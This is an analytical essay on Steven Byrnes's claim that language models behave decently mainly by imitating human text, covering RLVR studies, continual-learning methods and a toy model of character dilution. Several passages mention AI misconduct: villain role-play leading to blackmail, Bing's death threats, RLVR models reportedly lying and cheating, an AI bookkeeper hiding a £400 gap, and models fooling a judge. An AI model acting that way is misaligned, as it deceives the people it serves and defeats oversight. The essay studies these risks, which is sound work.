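Human writing includes murder plots, propaganda and many stories about machines that turn on their makers. In 2022, Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, imagined a model that concludes it is the superintelligence in such a story and behaves accordingly. Cohen and Hutter answer that most text comes from ordinary people, so a model has little reason to think it is in a story unless someone sets one up. Even if it did play the villain, it would be imitating an author who doesn't know how to take over the world.

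This answer works for world domination, which no author can plan in working detail, but not for blackmail or a convincing fake invoice, which plenty of authors can write. A model that can send emails and run programs may carry out what it writes for a villain. Byrnes himself lists fiction among the reasons a language model's training data differs from human behaviour. He adds that models can generalise in ways people wouldn't, citing the death threats that an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot made to users.

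Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2023 that these models are predictors, not imitators. He often compares a language model to an actress behind a mask, who can play a kind character without being kind. Byrnes thinks this assumes that models predict as humans do, expecting something and then separately deciding what to do about it. An actress has her own reasons for saying her lines, but a pretrained model's predictions become its output without any further decision.

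Byrnes is right that nothing in the procedure requires a hidden performer, but predicting a person can still take different computation from being one. A chemist writing up an experiment copies the result from her instrument, while a model predicting her report has to work the result out or guess it. Two processes can therefore produce the same text in different ways, and the difference may appear only in situations unlike the training data. Imitation makes decent behaviour likely where people have often written about similar cases, and less certain elsewhere.

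### Bits or success rates?

How much of a language model's ability does imitation supply? Byrnes's answer is about 99%, with post-training responsible for the other 1%. To support this he offers figures, which he calls "somewhat-made-up", for the chance that a model gives a correct answer when asked for a difficult proof. To compare the stages, we can count each doubling of that chance as one bit:

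bits gained = log₂(chance after ÷ chance before)

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof afterwards | Bits gained | Success rate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 10⁻⁵⁰ | – | – |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156.1 | 10⁴⁷ |
| RLHF | 1% | 3.3 | 10 |
| RLVR | 30% | 4.9 | 30 |

Post-training supplies about 8 bits out of 164, or 5%. This is more than Byrnes's 1%, but it still supports his general point that pretraining supplies most of the bits needed to find the proof among all the strings of text a network could produce. On the other measure, post-training multiplies the success rate by 300.

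The share of bits depends heavily on the length of the answer. If the proof were so much longer that a random network's chance of writing it were 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, the same post-training would supply only 0.5% of the bits but be just as useful. A random network is also an odd baseline, since nobody would use one. Counting bits shows where most of the information in the answer came from, but that information includes the grammar, the notation and the rules of logic.

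The success rate shows what the model can be relied on to do. A user needs 693 attempts for an even chance of getting a correct proof at a 0.1% success rate, but only two at 30%. If she can check proofs automatically, the first model is still usable, though it takes many more attempts. Otherwise it is nearly useless, because she can't pick out the one good proof in a thousand. Most decisions in running a company can't be checked automatically either, and they are among the things Byrnes expects AGI to handle. But the factor by which training raises the success rate is a poor guide to where an ability came from. If a better pretrained model already found the proof 15% of the time, training it to reach 30% would only double its success rate.

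For safety, the change in behaviour matters more than the share of bits. Suppose the behaviour with a 0.1% chance were a way of deceiving the user. The same 8 bits would make it happen in almost a third of conversations, even though 95% of the information would still have come from imitating people.

### Three studies of what RLVR adds

Byrnes supports his claim with invented numbers, but in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* he also cites three studies from 2025 that play down the role of RLVR.

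*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR by giving them many attempts at each problem. Its measure, pass@k, is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a pretrained model, or *base model*, solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%, and RLVR raises A to 90% but reduces B to zero. With one attempt at each, average success rises from 5.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each, the base model is almost certain to solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model can solve only A.

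Results in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures roughly matched this. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. In a separate training run, success on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

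The base models' late successes could have been lucky guesses, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. The trained model had also solved 25, and at least one attempt contained valid reasoning for 23 of them. Byrnes says he isn't sure how far to trust the study's numbers.

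Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get the benefits of reinforcement learning without any training. If RLVR mostly makes a model's likeliest answers likelier, a different way of choosing answers should have the same effect. They raised the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power, so that an answer twice as likely as another became sixteen times as likely. Nobody can calculate this for every possible answer, so their program approximated it:

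1. The base model writes a stretch of text.
2. The program picks a random point in the text, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program compares how probable the two versions are according to the base model, and on that basis keeps the old one or switches to the new one.
4. After ten rounds, the model writes the next stretch.

The sampling method raised one seven-billion-weight model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 49.6% to 74.8%. Reinforcement learning on similar problems raised it to 78.5%. On a programming test that was unlike the training problems, the sampling method scored 57.3% and the trained model 53.7%. The method generated almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary use. It beat reinforcement learning most clearly on a third model, Phi-3.5-mini, but the baseline there was weak, because reinforcement learning had barely improved that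 model at mathematics and had made it worse at programming.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) built hybrids of a base model and a model trained to reason. They sorted the trained model's reasoning into between 5 and 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they found a pattern that made the base model take such a step when added to its internal activity. The base model then wrote the answer, and wherever the two models would have chosen different tokens, the trained model's activity determined which pattern to add.

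For four models trained by reinforcement learning alone, the hybrids recovered an average of about 76% of the improvement over the base model, according to the paper's 2026 conference version. The researchers adjusted only about 5 to 12% of tokens. When they replaced the learned patterns with random ones, the hybrids did worse than the base model.

They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has. But knowing when to do something can be most of a skill. Someone who has just learned the rules of chess can make any move a grandmaster makes, but doesn't know when to make it. The hybrids also did worse on harder problems than the average suggests. For the two largest models trained this way, they recovered about 90% of the improvement in school mathematics but only 50 to 60% on MATH500.

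Yue and colleagues and Venhoff and colleagues both found that *distillation*, in which a model learns to predict reasoning written by a stronger model, works differently. It gave models abilities that their base versions seemed to lack, and the hybrids recovered only 11% of the improvement. Distillation is also imitation, but of text from a machine that reinforcement learning may already have shaped. The argument that decency comes with imitation is weaker here because the model isn't copying a person.

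### Later results that complicate the picture

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Karan and Du's explanation on harder problems. They used 120 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and a model with four billion weights. Reinforcement learning raised the model's success rate on a single attempt from 10.0% to 19.3%. Karan and Du's sampling method, which had also helped this model on MATH500, brought no consistent gain on AIME and left more answers unfinished.

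The researchers then let the base model write, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin its answer with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35% of the gain by itself, so the later substitutions mattered more. Using the base model's own first choice at the points of disagreement recovered only about half the gain, so the particular choices that reinforcement learning had taught were important.

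Substitutions made the base model's answers nearly twice as long. Each substituted token changes the text the model continues from, so a few of them can redirect the whole answer. Here the base model, which had only learned to predict text, produced 96% of the tokens, but the other 4% accounted for most of the improvement. The share of imitated tokens is therefore a misleading measure of how much imitation contributed to the answers' success.

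Karan and Du's method may have failed on AIME partly because it searches inefficiently. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a later paper with the same main title as theirs, describes a version that starts its rewrites where the model is most uncertain about the next token, and reports that this draws out more of the base model's ability. Zhang and colleagues didn't test that version.

Others dispute the claim that RLVR only selects. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that by making a model better at small tasks it can already do, RLVR builds long chains of reasoning that the base model lacked. Arithmetic shows why this is plausible. If a proof needs ten steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time, it completes the proof about once in 170,000 attempts. If training raises each step to 90%, it succeeds 35% of the time. The base model could sometimes do each step, but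 a thousand attempts would almost certainly not have produced the whole proof.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordinary RLVR stays within the base model's limits because it can't reward answers the model never produces. It also argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can take a model past those limits. If that is right, the limit that Yue and colleagues found results partly from how developers chose the problems.

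The evidence supports a weaker claim than Byrnes's 99%. In open models with up to 32 billion weights, pretraining supplies nearly all the individual skills, while RLVR greatly changes how reliably the model combines them. Whether the combination counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition. Under any definition, a system that can reliably finish long projects raises safety concerns that its unreliable predecessor didn't.

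These experiments show where mathematical and programming skills come from, but none of them measured kindness or honesty. Byrnes needs a further step to conclude that those traits have the same source and survive the same training. He mentions anecdotal reports from heavy users that models trained with RLVR lie and cheat more than earlier ones. He also notes that some early training environments had faults that rewarded cheating.

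### How much of training is reinforcement learning in 2026?

A reader of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, so studies of older models may soon be out of date. Neither the reader nor Byrnes gives a figure for 2026, and the experiments above used small research models instead of the largest commercial ones. This evidence therefore doesn't establish how large the share is in the leading models, or support a confident claim that they are still 99% imitators.

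A figure for computing power would only partly answer the question. Suppose a model uses 10,000 tokens on a problem and a checker marks the answer right or wrong. The mark carries at most one bit of information, and only about 0.08 bits on average if the model succeeds 1% of the time. In pretraining, the same number of tokens would provide 10,000 separate corrections. A company could therefore use half its computing power for RLVR while most of the information in the weights still came from text. But a small amount of information can still change the success rate enormously, as the proof example showed.

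Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, told Byrnes that developers could move continuously from language models to systems like MuZero, perhaps by using a language model as one component. He agreed that the two kinds of system could differ greatly in how safe they are. If he is right that the path is continuous, the reassurance from imitation may weaken gradually as rewards determine more of what the model does.

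### Did evolution give brains a pretraining of their own?

A newborn foal stands within hours, so animals don't start from nothing either. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has compared pretraining to a crude form of evolution, because both provide a starting point for later learning. If the comparison holds, pretraining makes a language model more like an animal.

But evolution and pretraining select for different things. Evolution keeps genes whose carriers reproduce, and never copies one animal's behaviour into another. Pretraining keeps weights that predict what people wrote. So evolution gave people motives, such as hunger and a liking for company, while pretraining gives a model samples of how people with those motives behave. The two also supply different amounts of information. A model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, far more than the human genome,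 and researchers dispute whether evolution put any ready-made knowledge into the cortex.

Quintin Pope, an AI safety researcher who is much more optimistic than Byrnes, thinks human values form in much the same way as a language model's tendencies. Both systems, he argues, learn about the world mostly by prediction, and a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning directs what they do. For example, people who try ice cream come to want more because they evolved circuits that reward sugar and fat. The genome couldn't encode a love of ice cream directly. Pope concludes that developers should avoid rewarding bad actions, which he admits isn't easy. He also expects AI systems to resemble people more than their designs alone would suggest, because most of their training data comes from people.

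Byrnes would accept the story about sugar and fat, but he and Pope differ over what prediction contributes to action. Byrnes thinks people learn through prediction that queuing leads to ice cream, and rewards give them a reason to queue. In a language model, prediction already produces the behaviour, and rewards then adjust it. The same "small amount" of reinforcement learning therefore affects behaviour much more in the brain than in a language model. Training language models harder on rewards makes Pope's comparison more accurate, but it also weakens the human influence that makes him hopeful.

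The comparison with evolution also leaves out brain-like AGI, which by default would have neither human social instincts nor behaviour copied from people who have them. A language model that stays close to its pretrained state may therefore treat people more like a human would than a brain-like AGI would, even though the brain-like AGI learns more like a human.

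## Do language models that keep learning do so in the way people do?

People have one kind of memory that stores events quickly and another that learns slowly, and the first helps to train the second. A language model's context seems to correspond to the fast memory and its weights to the slow one. But when a typical chatbot session ends, nothing passes from the context to the weights unless a company collects the text and trains the model on it. How closely a model's learning resembles a person's depends on the method, and companies and researchers are pursuing four main methods.

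### Notes and retrieved memories

One method saves text and leaves the weights alone. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay that expects this to be enough for most practical purposes, describes the routine:

1. The model does a task, and everything it reads and writes along the way stays in its context.
2. At the end, it writes a few short notes that will be useful every time, such as "this company prefers German", and longer documentation of what it did and learned.
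3. A program puts the short notes into the context of every later session. The documentation stays on disk, where the model can search it.

Claude and ChatGPT already save memories in roughly this way. Writing good notes is hard because the model has to work out which of its knowledge came from its context, then guess what a fresh copy would do with it. ChatGPT has stored plenty of irrelevant memories. According to the essay, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 keeps bringing up a note about an apple in unrelated conversations.

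Space in the context is also limited. Suppose a context holds a million tokens, a task needs half of it, and each task adds 1,000 tokens of notes. At ten tasks a day, the notes fill the other half in 50 days. The author expects a newer model to arrive by then, compress the old notes and carry on. The author also suggests, but hasn't tried, training models to write better notes by giving one copy's notes to fresh copies and rewarding all of them for how well the fresh copies do.

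Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, are less hopeful about notes alone. They point out that models get worse at using their context as it grows, and that stored memories either pile up without limit or lose detail when compressed. A frozen model also can't adapt to fundamental changes in its work.

### Training on users' reactions

Cursor retrains Composer on its users' reactions about every five hours, so at least one commercial product has weights that change through use. This method needs a lot of data. According to *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a record of one job over a day or a month is too little to teach a model new things reliably, though it may bring out knowledge the model already had. Cursor gets enough data by pooling reactions from many users. Composer therefore learns what tends to satisfy programmers in general, whereas the joiner learned from her own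 tenons and her master.

Developers do something similar, but more slowly, when they train a new model on text published since they trained the last one. A reader of the essay recommends putting documentation online so that the next generation of models will learn it during training.

### Turning a document into weights

A third method converts a document into a small change to the weights. The change takes the form of a *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), an adapter that adds the product of two thin tables of numbers, B and A, to a large table of weights, W:

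W′ = W + αBA

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million weights. At rank 8, B has 1,000 rows and 8 columns and A has 8 rows and 1,000 columns, so the adapter holds 16,000 numbers. The scale α sets how strongly the adapter affects the output. W doesn't change, so removing the adapter removes whatever the model learned through it.

One way to find those numbers is *context distillation*, in which one copy of the model answers questions with the document in its context, and a second copy without the document learns by gradient descent to give the same answers. This is too slow to repeat for every document a user opens. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to read a document once and output the adapter directly. During training, they corrected this network whenever the adapted model's answers differed from those of a copy that had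 the document in its context.

On SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, a model with two billion weights used the adapter to answer questions without the passage, and did 82.5% as well as it did with the passage in its context. Making the adapter took less than a second. On a sample of 100 passages, ordinary context distillation with 100 practice questions took more than ten minutes per passage and still scored lower. In another test, the model had to recover a four-digit number hidden in filler text. It could normally handle about 8,000 tokens, but with adapters it almost always recovered the number from texts of up to 40,000.

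The method did less well on DROP, a test that requires more reasoning about a passage, where the adapted model reached about 66% of its performance when given the text. Charakorn and colleagues also suspect that their network builds in the assumption that every later question will be about the stored document. Their main experiments store one document at a time, whereas the joiner's second month builds on her first. Other researchers are extending the approach. *Latent Merger* (2026) combines the codes from which such a network produces its adapters, and *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) generates the adapter for all of a model's layers jointly rather than layer by layer.

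Context distillation is also limited by how well the first copy understands the document. The second copy learns to answer as the first would with the document in context, so training the adapter also reproduces the first copy's misunderstandings.

### Layers that learn at different speeds

In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) build the updating into the model itself. They begin with the *transformer*, the network design behind today's leading language models. Its *attention* layers relate each token to earlier ones, so they respond to every new token. Its *feedforward* layers, which hold much of what the model learned in pretraining, stay fixed after training. The researchers see these as opposite extremes in how often part of a model adapts.

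Their own design, Hope, fills in the range between them with several feedforward blocks that update at different intervals. A fast block adapts quickly to new material but soon overwrites it. A slower block may still hold what the fast one has lost, and links between the blocks can bring it back.

To test this, the researchers had models learn to translate from Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with very few speakers, from material in their context. On each language alone, Hope did at least as well as an ordinary model. When the models learned one language after the other, the ordinary model's translations became much worse, but a version of Hope with three extra levels of memory did almost as well as the ordinary model had on each language alone. Hope also came first in three tests of learning new categories one after another, such as types of question that customers ask a bank.

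The models that Behrouz and colleagues trained from scratch had at most 1.3 billion weights. For the tests on categories, they adapted existing models with up to 8 billion by pretraining them on another 15 billion tokens. Ordinary transformers still did better at recalling details from a text. The researchers say they haven't solved forgetting in general.

| Method | What changes | When it changes | Where it is in use |
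|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and memories | Text stored outside the model | During or after a session | Claude, ChatGPT |
| Training on users' reactions | All the weights | About every five hours at Cursor | Composer |
| Doc-to-LoRA | A small adapter | In under a second per document | Research models |
| Hope | Some layers' weights | At set intervals while the model reads | Research models |

Companies don't always disclose how their models work, so some products may use methods like the last two without saying so.

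### Why new learning damages old learning

When a network learns something new, it can lose much of what it learned before, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. Even a very small network can show this. Suppose the bakery's AI bookkeeper is a network with two weights that decides which invoices to pay today. One weight is for invoices from the flour mill and the other is for invoices marked urgent, and the network adds up the weights that apply. A total of 1 means "pay now" and 0 means "wait".

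1. In the first month, it trains on urgent invoices from the mill, which should score 1. Both weights start at zero and rise together to 0.5.
2. In the second month, it trains only on ordinary invoices from the mill, which should score 0. Only the mill weight applies to them, so gradient descent lowers that weight from 0.5 to 0.
3. An urgent invoice from the mill now scores only 0.5, although nothing in the second month contradicted the first month's lesson.

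A weight of 0 for the mill and 1 for urgency would satisfy both lessons. The bookkeeper would approach these weights if its training alternated between the two kinds of invoice. Its score for an urgent mill invoice would rise towards 1, from 0.5 after the first round to 0.75 after the second and 0.875 after the third.

The most common remedy for forgetting, called *replay*, mixes stored examples of old tasks into the training on new ones. Another, *elastic weight consolidation*, penalises changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks. Dorovatas and colleagues say such methods have made strong progress, but they still consider forgetting a persistent problem for systems that learn only by changing their weights.

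### Do context and weights play the parts of hippocampus and cortex?

A brain also has to learn a new face immediately without damaging what it knows about other faces. According to the theory of *complementary learning systems*, which McClelland and colleagues proposed in 1995, the brain divides this work between two regions. The hippocampus quickly records individual experiences and keeps them distinct, while the cortex changes slowly and picks up what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus later replays these experiences, often during sleep, gradually training the cortex. Because replay spreads this training over many small changes, the cortex can learn from the new experience without losing its older knowledge.

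In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) call language models "strikingly similar" to this. They compare the weights to the cortex, because both accumulate general knowledge slowly, and learning in context to the hippocampus and working memory, because all three take in new details immediately. Fine-tuning would then correspond to replay during sleep.

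The comparison is reasonable for speed, but it leaves out how the two stores connect. In people, memories routinely pass from the fast store to the slow one. A chatbot's context doesn't change its weights, however important the conversation was. Behrouz and colleagues compare this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but can't form lasting new ones. Saved notes help such a model as a diary helps such a person, but the model only reads them back into its context, and its weights stay the same.

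Fine-tuning makes the connection only if a developer trains the model on what was in its contexts. Cursor does this, so Composer is the deployed example closest to the theory. But engineers decide which exchanges count and how to score them, while the hippocampus needs no outside party to select its recordings. Doc-to-LoRA moves a document from the context into an adapter, but the adapter doesn't gradually become part of the old weights. Hope changes some of its own weights as it reads, but Behrouz and colleagues say it imitates only the first stage of human memory formation, in which the brain stabilises a memory soon after the event. It doesn't imitate the later replay, which they consider at least as important.

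It isn't clear which part of a language model corresponds to the hippocampus. *Prosaic Continual Learning* compares the context to human working memory, which holds about ten items, and the documentation on disk to the hippocampus. That seems a better match for how long each store lasts, because the hippocampus keeps memories for much longer than a typical session. But neither a context nor a file is much like human memory in other ways, since both keep text word for word.

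Dorovatas and colleagues propose building the missing connection. Their system would use a long-term memory to answer users. In quiet periods, it would replay that memory to train the core model, and compress or discard old entries. The system is still a plan, and they describe the general problem as largely open.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests that people have to move memories into the cortex because their working memory is so small, and that a model whose context could hold a career's worth of notes might never need to do the same. This would be true if notes could contain everything a person gains by learning, but Byrnes denies that they can.

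### Can a model learn how to learn by imitation?

Byrnes distinguishes having information from understanding it. He imagines giving a man from 30,000 BC the contents of a thousand modern textbooks and asking him to design a cheaper laser scanner. The man looks up the safety limit for pulsed lasers, but he doesn't know what a laser, a nanosecond or a beam diameter is. He would need years of study before the textbooks were any use to him.

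In March 2026, Byrnes argued that a model with frozen weights can't learn how to keep learning by imitating people who do. His example is a program from 2013 that taught itself to play Atari games. Suppose a transformer watches this program improve over a million moves and learns to predict each move. Its developers then freeze its weights and let it play by predicting its own next move. Byrnes doubts that the transformer would keep improving over the next ten million moves until it played better than anything it had seen.

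The Atari program improved because its weights kept changing, and each change built on earlier ones. The frozen imitator would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes in its *activations*, the temporary numbers it computes from its context. Byrnes thinks no practical transformer could do this for a large learning program over millions of steps. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could, because it could search through every possible program until it found the learner. In practice, he says, the only way to know what a learner will become after millions of updates is to carry them out, and a system that does so is no longer imitating. He allows that activations can reproduce a few updates, perhaps equivalent to what a person learns in a minute.

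Some researchers claim to have trained imitators of this kind. Byrnes thinks they have confused learning from a teacher with learning how to learn. If you watch a friend take twenty attempts to beat an opponent in a video game, and then beat it yourself in two, you have learned how to beat that opponent, but not necessarily how to learn. He suggests a clearer test, in which the training records stop before the teacher has finished improving. An imitator that had learned how to learn would keep improving past the teacher's best score in those records. One reader thought a published graph already showed this, but later agreed he had misread it.

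Another reader tried something simpler, training a small network to imitate a standard strategy for choosing among slot machines. He used records of 50 rounds and reported that the network went on learning successfully until round 100. The strategy only has to track how often it has tried each machine and how well each one paid, which a handful of activations can hold. If the result is right, a network can learn to imitate a very simple learner, but this is little evidence about imitating a learner with billions of weights.

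A third reader objected that the same argument would once have seemed to rule out models that can find their way around an unfamiliar program and work on it for hours. Byrnes replied that a system that has already read billions of lines of code can do this without learning anything new. Similarly, people can picture a pink fuzzy microphone falling out of a helicopter into a stadium full of rabbits without learning anything, because they already know all the parts. He may be right, but this reply makes his claim hard to test, because he could describe almost any success as a new combination of old knowledge. A fair test would require deciding in advance what the model doesn't know.

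### A model that has never seen linear algebra

Byrnes proposes a thought experiment to test whether language models keep learning the way people do. Developers would remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a language model's training text. They would then put linear algebra textbooks into the trained model's context and ask it difficult questions that the books don't answer directly. Nobody has run this experiment, but Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail.

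Linear algebra is the mathematics of vectors, which are lists of numbers, and matrices, which are tables of numbers that turn one vector into another. Its concepts depend heavily on each other. For example, a typical textbook sentence relates a matrix to a row operation and an elementary matrix, and a reader who knows none of these three terms can't understand it.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers and runs through all of them to produce each new token. Layer 5 can use what layer 4 computed about earlier tokens, but it can't send anything back to layer 4. This limits how many steps of reasoning can build on one another in a single run. If a model has 60 layers and needs three of them to process each new concept, at most 20 new concepts can build on one another before it has to produce a token. It then starts the next run from the first layer, with the same weights.

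A student with the same textbooks would also be lost at first. After some weeks her brain would have changed, and the sentence about matrices would make sense when she reread it. Byrnes says her notes are incidental to this. If she sent them back in time to her earlier self, she would still need weeks of study.

A reader replied that writing removes the limit on the number of steps. Each token the last layer produces can be fed to the first layer, so each run can begin where the previous one ended. The model could work out what a matrix does, write an explanation that suits its own early layers, and rely on it from then on. Transformers also keep a *cache* of activations for tokens already processed. By the full stop at the end of a good explanation, even an early layer might hold a rich representation of "matrix", which the model could use at later tokens much as it uses its weights. The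 reader thought that current models are bad at this, but that reinforcement learning could teach them to try several explanations and identify which ones work.

Byrnes answered that the model's own writing only adds more textbook material to the context. The books there already explain that a matrix transforms one list of numbers into another. Every time the model produces a token, it has to make sense of the books and its notes in a single run, "with fresh eyes". He thinks no text could explain eigenvectors, a fairly advanced concept, to such a model in one run.

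The reader agreed that this would settle the matter if true. He still thought such a text might exist for some model in the near future, though he was a little less confident than before. He added that automating AI research might not require learning this deep, because models already contain much of the knowledge needed. The exchange ended in disagreement about what a single run can do, and only an experiment could resolve it.

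The eigenvector is a useful example because someone who knows only arithmetic can follow a simple case. To multiply the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) by the list (1, 1), you multiply each row by the list, entry by entry, and add up the results for that row. This gives (3, 3), which is three times the original list. A list that a matrix only stretches or shrinks is an eigenvector of that matrix. A language model could probably follow this explanation without ever having seen the word "eigenvector".

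Explanations of this kind get longer as concepts accumulate. If each concept depends on two earlier ones, explaining a concept ten levels up in bottom-level terms takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, pieces. Someone who has learned the intermediate concepts can skip nearly all of this. A frozen model could write itself shorter summaries, but it would have to understand their terms afresh in every run. So notes may work well for new material close to what the model already knows, but less well the more new concepts build on each other.

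The translation tests fit this pattern, although they don't confirm it. A model that learns Kalamang from its context has to learn new words and grammar, but most of the words refer to things it already knows about. Byrnes also points out that companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, and that some people doing very original work find that models fall back on familiar ideas. Both facts are consistent with his view, but they would also be true if learning in context worked but was less efficient than pretraining.

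### Programs that change the weights

Byrnes's argument is about models with frozen weights. Composer, Doc-to-LoRA and Hope all change some weights after the original training, so the argument doesn't show that any of them must fail.

A model could learn linear algebra this way, at least in part. A program could give it matrix multiplication exercises, check the answers and adjust the weights, so that the model would already know some of the concepts when it returned to the textbook. Doc-to-LoRA alone might not be enough, because it trains a model to answer as it would with the book in its context window, and Byrnes expects a model with the book in context to be confused. When a reader mentioned Doc-to-LoRA, Byrnes called the ideas "cool" but said they weren't continual learning in his sense, which requires new knowledge to keep building on itself.

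Byrnes also thinks a group of language models with no outside help couldn't invent useful new concepts and train them into their own weights. A reader pointed to a recent system that seemed to make mathematical progress much as people do. Byrnes replied that it relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, whereas people did mathematics for thousands of years without one. He declined to argue further and said that time would tell.

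Another critic long agreed with Byrnes that learning in context isn't enough. The critic now leans towards betting that occasional fine-tuning, or training a model on its own reasoning, will be enough, partly because his earlier scepticism made his predictions worse. This is a guess about what engineers will manage to build, and it doesn't conflict with Byrnes's argument about frozen weights.

### Have language models invented new concepts in mathematics?

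In the same discussion, Byrnes said mathematicians seemed to agree that language models, despite their impressive results, had not produced useful new conceptual frameworks. Because his claim is about frameworks, a new theorem alone would not refute it.

Suppose a model proved a famous conjecture and wrote the proof in Lean. Anyone could run the checker to confirm the result, provided the formal statement meant the same as the original conjecture. Without a formal proof, other mathematicians would have to work through the argument before relying on it.

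A correct proof doesn't have to contain a new concept. Lean checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and a proof can pass by combining known techniques in a new way. Mathematicians usually find out whether a concept is useful by using it in later work, which can take years. A model could therefore prove many new theorems before anyone knew whether it had invented a useful concept.

To show open-ended learning, a model that formed a useful new concept would also have to retain it and develop others from it. If a developer trained a later model on the first model's proofs, any new concepts in them could enter the later model's weights, but this would happen through further training, which Byrnes's argument allows.

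## Does the influence of human text survive long continual learning?

Each round of further training moves a language model's weights away from their pretrained values. If a model behaves decently mainly because it imitates people, it might lose that decency after enough training. Byrnes expects this of any language model that could keep learning without limit. His argument uses the sealed box scenario, in which millions of models would have to produce the equivalent of centuries of science with no human input.

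### Why Byrnes expects the influence to fade

Byrnes doubts that language models could make such progress at all. If they could, he argues, they would need a test of which new ideas to keep, and that test would act as an objective. In the discussion under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he adds that the models would have to keep changing their weights until nearly all the data they had trained on came from inside the box. By then, he argues, "all the niceness of pretraining gets diluted away", and the models would pursue the objective ruthlessly.

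The test matters because it supplies the new information when a model trains on its own answers. Suppose a model answers a question with A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. If it trains on a large sample of its own answers, 70% of them are A, so it learns nothing. If it samples in a way that favours its more likely answer, for instance by squaring the probabilities, A rises to 84% after one round and 97% after two, whether or not A is right. But if a test rejects half of the A answers and accepts every B, A falls from 70% to 54%.

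Byrnes's proposed experiment with linear algebra would help to show whether the models would have to change their weights. Whether the test rewards ruthlessness depends on what it measures, since a company's profits can reward fraud but a proof checker can't. The people who design the training decide whether it includes anything besides new knowledge. The word "diluted" implies that learning new science weakens a model's character roughly in proportion to how much it learns, and experiments have begun to test parts of this claim.

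### A toy model of dilution

A simple formula makes the disagreement more precise. It is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any real system. Let s be the share of the influence on a model's behaviour that comes from people, through pretraining or through later character training. Each update replaces a fraction δ of the existing influence, and a share c of each update consists of character training:

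s′ = (1 − δ)s + δc

If s starts at 100% and δ is 1%, the human share changes as follows:

| Share of each update devoted to character (c) | After 100 updates | After 500 updates | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | Below 1% | 0 |
| 10% | 43% | 11% | 10% |
| 50% | 68% | 50% | 50% |

Smaller updates slow the decline, but they don't change where it ends, which depends only on c. Byrnes's conclusion corresponds to the top row.

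The human share can also survive if the model gradually stops learning. If each update is 1% smaller than the one before, s levels off at about 37% even with no character training. A product that keeps doing the same job might learn this way, but the models in the box have to keep inventing new sciences.

A 10% share can keep the AI bookkeeper with the missing £400 honest if reporting the gap would satisfy the owner almost as much as hiding it, but not if it would satisfy her much less. Suppose the bookkeeper scores each plan by adding 10% of the plan's honesty score to 90% of the owner's expected satisfaction. Hiding the gap scores 0 for honesty and 1 for satisfaction, for a total of 0.9. Reporting it scores 1 for honesty, so if the owner's satisfaction would be 0.95, the total is 0.955 and the bookkeeper reports the gap. If her satisfaction would be only 0.8, the total is 0.82 and the bookkeeper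 hides the gap.

Developers could instead reject any updated model that fails an honesty test based on human standards. The share of human text would then matter less than how hard the test was to fool.

### Can continued character training prevent this?

One reader thought character training had a more than 50% chance of holding if developers continued it while the model learned. In the toy model, continuing the training means keeping c above zero. Byrnes called the idea interesting but doubted it would work in the box.

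Byrnes expects character training to work less well as a model moves away from its pretrained state, because the training relies on patterns in human text. In the kind he has in mind, developers put a statement such as "I will be honest" before a model's answers and rely on honest answers being more likely to follow. This works because people who write such things usually mean them. If everyone who had ever written "I'm gonna be honest" had then told a lie, the same training would make the model dishonest.

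We can add this to the toy model by making the effect of character training proportional to the human influence that remains, which replaces c with c × s:

s′ = (1 − δ)s + δcs

With δ at 1% and c at 10%, s is now about 40% after 100 updates and 1% after 500, and it keeps falling towards zero instead of settling at a higher level. The disagreement therefore depends on whether character training brings in a standard from outside the model or relies on what is left of the old one.

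A frozen copy of the original model could provide an outside standard by judging the new model's answers. But Byrnes argues that if training pushes hard towards the judge's approval, the model will find answers that fool the judge, and if training pushes gently, it won't pull back a model that has drifted far. There may be a workable strength in between, especially if people keep improving the judge. Nobody can do that inside the box, but a company's staff can write new examples and correct the judge, as long as they understand what the model has learned.

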